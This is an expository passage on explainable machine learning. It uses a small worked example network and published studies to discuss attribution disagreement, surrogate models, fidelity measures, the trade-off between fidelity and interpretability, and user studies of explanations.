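Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the text. Random variation between runs does not explain this, because repeated BoolQ runs gave agreement of at least 0.913. Open models attended to much the same words, yet one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's attributions on BoolQ. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither matching predictions nor matching mechanisms implies matching attributions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a general version of the problem, the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict almost equally well while relying on different features.

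Predictions agree more closely than attributions partly because two models that are usually right will tend to make similar predictions. Suppose two models give log-odds of 5 when the answer is yes and −5 when it is no, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. If half the answers are yes, the squared correlation between their predictions is 0.74, even though the models share only the answers. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the BoolQ questions by true answer, agreement on predictions fell to 0.498 for yes and 0.407 for no, close to the 0.43 for attributions. Among questions with the answer yes that both models got right, agreement was higher for attributions (0.559) than for predictions (0.214).

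An open model can still be a useful stand-in for some questions. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases, but it did so in only 47% of the others. Chance would give 29% in the strongly supported cases, and counting shared words gave 63%. The test covers constrained answers and leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not provide the necessary probabilities, so users cannot make this check for those models before relying on a stand-in.

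Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, report much better results for small models as stand-ins. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on a cheap model and used the explanations for an expensive one. These explanations kept over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made directly from the expensive model, at about 11% of the cost. The fidelity was high partly because they accepted a cheap model only if a statistical test indicated that it would keep at least 90%, and used it only on inputs where the two models gave the same answer.

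They also used a less demanding measure, a fidelity score, which is the share of altered inputs for which the explanation predicts the model's answer. Quite different attributions can score equally well. Suppose the example network's answer is "yes" when its output is at least 5, which happens only when parts 1 and 2 are both present. The sums 4z₁ + 3z₂ − z₃, −3 + 6z₁ + 5z₂ − z₃ and 3.5z₁ + 3.5z₂ all give the right answer on all eight masks, even though the last gives part 3 no weight.

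For some purposes, a simpler model only needs to match the network's answers. When Liu and colleagues used explanations to remove harmful examples from GPT-4o's prompts, its accuracy on film reviews rose to 94.0% with a cheap model's explanations and 94.2% with its own. Removing examples at random gave 87.1%.

### When a global surrogate is the right tool

A global surrogate is useful for questions about what a network does on a stated set of inputs, such as whether a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants under 25, but it cannot explain how the network computes its outputs. For example, the second network in the section on passing the output back gives the same outputs as the example network on all eight masks but computes them differently, so any surrogate fitted to those outputs would be the same for both networks.

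The network supplies the labels, so measuring agreement requires only running the network and the tree on more inputs. If they agree on all 1,000 randomly drawn inputs that were not used to fit the tree, the disagreement rate on inputs of that kind is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to other kinds of input, so a lender should also test the tree on applicants from another region or a later year.

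A surrogate can agree with the network overall but fail on a particular group of inputs. The three-number tree for the example network captures 95% of the variation overall but none of it among masks without part 1, where it always predicts 1. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable fit and flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

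The surrogate also has to suit the question being asked. *ShapShift* (2026) uses a tree to explain why a network's average prediction differs between two datasets. Ordinary tree growth groups inputs with the same prediction, which does not directly explain that difference, so *ShapShift* grows the tree to minimize the unexplained part.

Even a close copy can make the network appear to have problems that it does not have. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 clinical models, such as predictions that were too low for a subgroup of patients. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a script written for the three kinds of flaw found all 24. But Astra also reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of them failed a test chosen in advance. Most of the failures were real steps in the predictions that were too small to pass the test, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described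 something that was not in the model. A user can catch such errors by querying the original model on the patients in question.

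## How fidelity trades against ease of interpretation

An explanation with more terms can match a network more closely, but it gives people more to read. Plotting fidelity against the number of terms shows this trade-off as a curve, and anyone who simplifies a network has to choose a point on it.

### The curve for the example network

With all eight masks equally likely, the output of the example network has a variance of 7.5. Each row of the table gives the best fit that uses a constant and the listed terms:

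| Terms | Number of terms | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 1 | 53.3% |
| Parts 1 and 2 | 2 | 83.3% |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 86.7% |
| Parts 1 and 2 and their interaction | 3 | 96.7% |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 and the interaction | 4 | 100% |

With only single-part terms, the curve rises no higher than 86.7%. Replacing the term for part 3 with the interaction term adds 10 percentage points without increasing the number of terms, so fidelity depends on the kind of terms as well as how many there are.

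The number of terms is also a crude measure of complexity. The model 1.5 + 6z₁z₂ has one term, which applies when parts 1 and 2 are both present, and it captures 90% of the variance, more than three single-part terms capture together. But counting terms doesn't show whether people find one "both present" condition easier to read than three separate numbers.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, measured a curve like this for ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs and a collection of bird photographs. Their method works on the activations in the network's last feature map, a grid with one list of numbers for each position in the image. It approximates these activations as

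V = SP + U

where each row of P is a direction that stands for one concept, S gives the strength of each concept at each position, and U is the remainder. After this layer the network only averages over positions and applies a linear layer. The score for a class is therefore exactly a sum of concept contributions, a contribution from U and a constant. The explanation leaves out U, so all the lost fidelity comes from there.

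Zhang and colleagues varied the number of concepts per class from 5 to 50. They measured fidelity by how often the approximation chose the same label as the network and by the relative error in the class score. Fidelity improved with more concepts. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions that capture the most variation, had the best fidelity at every number of concepts. Non-negative factorization, which can add concepts but not subtract them, came close, though the gap widened with more concepts. Clustering, which assigns each position to a single concept, had the worst fidelity. Zhang and colleagues still recommend non-negative factorization, partly because its concepts did better in their tests with people.

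### How researchers measure fidelity

The curve for the example network uses R² on masked inputs, and R² depends on which masks are chosen. LIME's narrow fit, −3 + 6z₁ + 5z₂ − z₃, has an R² of 0.47 over all eight masks but is exact on the four masks that remove at most one part.

A related score, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change, over a chosen set of perturbations. If the test removes one part of the example network at a time, the attributions 6, 5 and −1 have an infidelity of 0, and the Shapley values 4, 3 and −1 have an infidelity of 2.67. If all eight masks are equally likely, the infidelities are 4 and 2, so the Shapley values score better.

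Sarpong and Commey give a formula for the attributions with the lowest possible infidelity on any chosen set of perturbations. For the eight masks, these attributions are 4.5, 3.5 and −0.5, with an infidelity of 1.25. The true effect of part 3 is −1 whatever else is present, so its attribution is half what it should be. Even attributions with the lowest possible infidelity can therefore be wrong for an individual part.

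Deletion tests, like the one Achtibat and colleagues ran on AttnLRP, depend only on the order of the attributions. So do insertion tests, which add the parts to a blank input one at a time. The attributions 4, 3 and −1 therefore get the same result as 400, 3 and −1. These tests can support a claim about which parts matter most, but not about how much each contributes.

Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing only the top-ranked parts, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those parts. A good explanation should have a large comprehensiveness drop and a small sufficiency drop, but interactions between parts can make this impossible. Suppose a function outputs 1 if both of its parts are present and 0 otherwise, and the explanation may name only one part. Removing the named part lowers the output from 1 to 0, which is perfect comprehensiveness, but keeping it alone also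 gives 0, which is the worst possible sufficiency. If either part is enough to produce a 1, the output stays at 1 in both tests, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness and perfect sufficiency. The poor score in each case does not show that the explanation named the wrong part.

A more serious problem is that when any of these tests masks an input, the network may fail because the input looks strange, as with LIME's grey patches, and not because useful information is missing. One remedy, remove and retrain, is to mask the top-ranked pixels in every image and train a new network on the masked images. If the new network is much less accurate than one trained with random pixels masked, the top-ranked pixels carried information. This requires a full training run for each masking level. It also tests a different network from the one being explained. If two features are copies of each other,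 the new network can use the unmasked copy, so accuracy stays high even though the original network depended on the masked one.

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimate the size of the problem without retraining. They blur pixels in order of importance and call the accuracy lost F. They then blur the least important pixels first and call that loss U. Each loss combines missing information with artefacts, and U can't be smaller than its own artefact share. But masks for important pixels may have different shapes from masks for unimportant ones, and so produce different artefacts. To correct for this, they repeat both tests with masks made for other, randomly chosen images. Those masks say nothing about which pixels matter in the image at hand, so any difference between the two losses, Fˢ − Uˢ, should come from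 artefacts. This gives an upper limit:

artefact share of F ≤ U + Fˢ − Uˢ

On ResNet-50 with a fifth of the pixels blurred, the limit was small enough to rank four gradient methods. SmoothGrad came first, and all four did better than a random ranking. The limit assumes that a mask creates similar artefacts on any image, which is plausible for blur but less so for masks that follow an object's outline.

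Another approach is to predict the effects of interventions that were not used to fit the explanation, as COAR does with unseen ablations. This test is stronger if the new interventions differ in kind from the old ones. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies the same idea to inputs. It tests on a different distribution because a predictor can do well on familiar inputs by interpolating between known answers.

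Different fidelity measures can also rank the same methods differently. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method ranked first by one was often ranked last by another. A fidelity score is of little use to readers unless they know which perturbations were used to compute it.

### The smallest set of inputs that preserves a prediction

The curve can also count inputs instead of terms. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) borrows its approach from data compression, where a shorter file (a lower rate) usually means a larger error (more distortion). It keeps a set S of inputs at their actual values, replaces the others with random values, and measures the expected squared change in the output:

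D(S) = E[(f(x) − f(y))²]

Here x is the original input and y is a copy of x with random values outside S. For any permitted distortion ε, the rate R(ε) is the size of the smallest set S with D(S) ≤ ε, and that set is the explanation.

For the example network at 111, with the other parts decided by coin flips:

| Parts kept | Distortion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5 |
| Part 1 | 10.5 |
| Part 2 | 15.5 |
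| Part 3 | 27.5 |
| Parts 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 |

Keeping parts 1 and 2 preserves the prediction almost completely, even though a sum of single-part terms is off by 1. The set can be small because it only has to include the parts, not how they combine. Keeping only part 3 is worse than keeping nothing, because part 3 lowers the output and moves the average further from 7.

With three parts, it is easy to check every set, but the paper proves that finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. The proof uses yes/no inputs and logical circuits, which ReLU networks of moderate size can reproduce. The problem is to decide whether some set of at most k inputs keeps the answer the same with at least a given probability. This is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP, which contains many familiar search problems. It is hard partly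 because an algorithm has to search over sets and, for each set, average over random values of the other inputs.

Approximating the smallest sufficient set is also hard in the worst case. With d inputs, keeping all of them gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest sufficient one. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor. The proof converts a logical formula into a circuit that has a small sufficient set if some assignment makes the formula true, and only very large ones otherwise. A fast algorithm with a substantially better guarantee could tell these cases apart, so it would solve the problem of deciding whether a formula can be made true, for which no fast algorithm is known.

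Trained networks may be easier than these circuits, and the theorem does not rule out methods that usually work. The paper's own method gives each input a score from 0 to 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize distortion plus a penalty on the total score. It avoids sampling by treating the values in each layer as normally distributed and estimating their mean and variance. On handwritten digits, its ranking lowered the distortion faster than the rankings from seven other methods, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. On colour photographs, its distortion fell fastest when few pixels were fixed, but other methods did better with larger sets. Part of the method's lead comes from the comparison itself, which measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimizes.

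### Whether simpler explanations help people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the broadest direct test of simplicity. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with the help of a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and people either saw its coefficients or saw only its predictions. All four versions made the same predictions for the apartments used to compare them, so any difference came from the presentation.

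In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Another 252 estimated prices without a model. People shown the two coefficients were clearly the best at guessing the predictions, while people shown eight were worse than the other groups, including those shown none. Showing people how a model works can therefore make its predictions harder to guess if there is too much to take in.

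People who understood the model better did not use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although they would have been more accurate if they had adopted the predictions. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

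A second experiment with lower prices gave the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the fourth experiment, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared when a note pointed out unusual apartments. An interface that shows how a model works may therefore also need to warn users about inputs where the model is likely to fail. The participants were members of the public using linear models, and professionals with a daily stake in the outcome might behave differently.

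Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested a complexity count more directly. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand and to say how it would change if the input changed slightly. People were less accurate when the model took more arithmetic steps to run. For explanations built from concepts, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which most participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts and were most accurate with at most eight. Zhang and colleagues' curve runs to 50 concepts, so much of its gain in fidelity comes from using more concepts than people in that study could use well.

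These studies concern models whose outputs people can, in principle, calculate themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a neural network's outputs. The 32 participants, students with some training in computer science or statistics, gave more than 2,100 answers about two networks. One network classified film reviews and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

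In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the test. In the other test, they saw an input and predicted the network's output on an edited version of it, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. The design avoided several faults of earlier studies. The explanations never covered the test inputs, so they could not reveal the answers. The networks were wrong on half of the test items, so knowing the true answer didn't help. Students had to answer every question, which prevented a method from scoring well by covering only easy cases.

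The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Without explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on incomes.

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 11.25 | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
| Prototypes (similar known cases) | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | 9.53 |
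| Steps to the decision boundary | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| All four combined | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's gain of 11.25 points (±8.8) on incomes and the prototypes' gain of 9.53 points (±8.6) on edited inputs. One false positive in 20 tests would be unsurprising at the usual 5% level, so even these two gains need replication. With such wide margins, the study could also have missed useful effects of several points.

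In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated the combined explanation among the best, yet it brought no clear improvement. Their ratings also did not predict which explanations helped them with edited inputs. These results are a reason not to choose the balance between fidelity and ease of interpretation by asking people which explanation they like.

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as a simulator that predicts the network's output from an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used this method to compare attributions for single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases. Phrase pairs helped most in 9 of 12 cases, by up to 7.9 F1 points. By the paper's complexity measure, they were about as simple as single words and simpler than word pairs. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*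 (2026), which explained answers to questions about a text, naming the most influential sentence helped the simulator more than adding individual words to it. Rewriting the explanation in more fluent language did not reliably help. The results for phrases and sentences fit the example network, where choosing the right unit improved the curve more than adding terms did.

Tests in which language models use explanations to predict a network's outputs do not show that people would benefit equally. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds signs that language models often ignore the explanation and answer from their own knowledge of the task. Evaluators can hide the class names to prevent this, but then an explanation that reveals the names can score well without describing the network.

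### When an explanation narrows down the model

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and easy to read, and still leave a reader knowing almost nothing new about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use this observation to define when an explanation is informative. They start with all the functions that the model could be, given what the reader already knows, and keep those that make the observed prediction. From these, they keep only the functions that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this last set is less complex than the set selected by the prediction alone.

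Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a set of functions is by how well its best member can fit random labels. A set that can fit any labels places no limit on what the model does elsewhere. Ruling out a few functions is therefore not enough, because the remaining set may be just as flexible.

On this definition, the gradient at one input is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. Any such function can be altered within a tiny region around the input so that it has the observed value and gradient there but behaves as before almost everywhere else. The explanation therefore excludes no pattern of behaviour on other inputs. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations, which give a nearby input with a different outcome, and for SHAP and anchors when the model could be any decision tree.

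Suppose a reader knows only that a model takes three yes/no inputs. The model has eight possible outputs, one for each combination of inputs. The prediction gives one output, and the three Shapley values give three equations for the other seven, which is too few to determine them. The gap grows quickly with more inputs, and at 20 there are 1,048,576 outputs but only 21 equations. But if the reader also knows that the 20-input model is additive, only 21 numbers are unknown, and the same equations determine them all.

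In the theorems, knowing more about the model can also make explanations informative. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small enough, SHAP and anchors if the model is a shallow tree, and counterfactuals if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a stated region around the input. These results concern what an explanation reveals about the whole function, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns behaviour near an input.

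This matters most in practice when the reader has no reason to trust the developer. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain AI decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods would satisfy it without extra information about the model. Their results cover tabular data and the worst case over a set of possible models. A developer who has tested a network and found it smooth knows more than the theorems assume, but an outside reader can use that knowledge only if the developer discloses it in a form that someone can check.

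### The separate dispute over accuracy

Simplifying an explanation reduces its fidelity, while replacing the network with a simpler model can make the predictions less accurate. Suppose the example network is always right. If a lender keeps the network and explains it with the best additive model, the decisions stay correct but the explanation is off by 1 on every mask. If the lender makes decisions with the additive model instead, the explanation is exact but the predictions have that same error of 1.

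Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off in a real network. Replacing ResNet-50's final layers with their concept approximation would make the explanations exactly right, but would lower accuracy by 2% to 5% with 30 or more concepts. As the linearity score showed, the loss of fidelity alone doesn't determine how much accuracy falls.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that this trade-off is often unnecessary in high-stakes decisions. She said that interpretable models frequently match black boxes when the data consists of meaningful features, so organizations should use them instead of explaining a black box afterwards. She added that an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also cite evidence that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones. The opposite view is just as common in the field. In *The Disagreement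 Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) say researchers developed explanations of finished models because deep networks are more accurate.

On tabular data, the benchmarks of additive models and the stroke-trial results support Rudin's claim in many cases. However, boosted trees are often more accurate, and additive models fail altogether on some datasets, such as poker hands. Her claim is best read as a reason to train an interpretable model and measure the difference in accuracy before choosing a black box.

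For images and language, however, models designed to be easier to interpret have performed worse. BagNets were less accurate than ordinary image networks, and weight-sparse transformers are far from matching current language models. A black box explained afterwards is often the only accurate option for these tasks, and the dispute then shifts to whether they should be automated at all.

### When explanation methods disagree

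A user who has chosen how simple an explanation should be may still get different answers from different methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often see the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost none compared the numbers themselves, because they knew different methods use different scales.

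The study then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on the seven-feature COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. On news text, LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 over patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels.

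Many of these disagreements need not be errors by either method. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. As in Han and colleagues' model recovery test, the first pair measures the effect of small changes and the second measures contributions relative to a reference, so opposite rankings can both be right. On the photographs, ranking thousands of individual pixels is also much noisier than ranking a few patches.

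Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When explanations disagreed, people chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. This can spare users from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater fidelity. Two methods can agree because the model has become simpler or because it has learned to produce matching explanations.

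Sarpong and Commey instead trace disagreements between methods to five design choices: the value function, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for dividing a score between layers. They recommend checking these choices before treating a disagreement as a finding. Before concluding that two methods really conflict, a user should check that both explain the same output in terms of the same parts, then compare their value functions and baselines, and then rerun each with more samples to see how much of the difference is random.

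They also propose a checklist of ten items to report with any attribution. Filled in for the example network's Shapley values of 4, 3 and −1, it looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The example network's output at 111 |
| Parts | Three inputs, shown with signs |
| Baseline | Mask 000, where the output is 1 |
| Value function | Absent inputs become 0 |
| Path or sampling | All six orders |
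| Axioms | Completeness, symmetry, dummy and additivity |
| Approximation error | None |
| Sanity check | Setting the hidden unit's output weight to 0 changes the values to 2, 1 and −1 |
| Fidelity and stability | R² of 0.73 over the eight masks; lowering every input by 0.01 moves part 1 from 4 to 3.94 |
| Known weaknesses | Does not show that parts 1 and 2 interact |

The checklist fits in a short table. Including it with every explanation would remove most of the confusion in the COMPAS comparison, but it doesn't specify which value function or baseline a user should choose.

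### Choosing a point for a purpose

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests judging an explanation by how much it could improve a decision beyond the information the decision-maker already has. In one of its analyses, the input features contained much information that people had not used, but the explanations on their own added little. On this view, the best balance between fidelity and ease of interpretation depends on the decision the explanation is meant to support.

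An engineer debugging a network can start with a fairly simple explanation. A short list of influential patches can suggest that a classifier detects snow, and a wrong suggestion does little harm because the engineer can test it by editing the snow out of some photographs and running the network again. Fidelity matters less than covering enough different predictions to find the fault. The engineer should still use at least two methods that define a feature's absence differently, since one may reveal a feature that the other hides.

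An auditor needs more fidelity on a stated group of inputs. When an auditor is checking whether a lender's model treats two groups differently, a surrogate with an average R² of 0.95 may miss the interaction between group and income that matters. The auditor should add terms to the surrogate until the remaining error is too small to change the conclusion for either group, and test the lender's model directly for any suspected effect. Local attributions from the lender are weak evidence without a guarantee about the model's smoothness or the region in which each attribution holds.

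A person affected by a decision usually needs a short explanation that is correct for their case. For this purpose, the most useful measure is fidelity to the decision rather than to the score. Suppose the example network approves an application when its output is at least 5. The statement "approval requires both part 1 and part 2" matches the decision on all eight masks, although the corresponding one-term model captures only 90% of the variation in the score. An applicant with only one of the two parts can also see from this statement what would have changed the outcome, which the attributions 4, 3 and −1 do not show.

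Such a short explanation leaves things out, and people may read more into it than it supports. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested ways of telling readers what a feature-importance explanation covers. Participants rated the explanation as less detailed when it came with a plain statement of its scope, probably because the statement drew attention to what was missing. A chatbot that gave the same clarification along with further information avoided this drop, and participants found it more useful. A lender might therefore give an applicant the one-line reason, state what it doesn't cover, and offer the fuller explanation on request.
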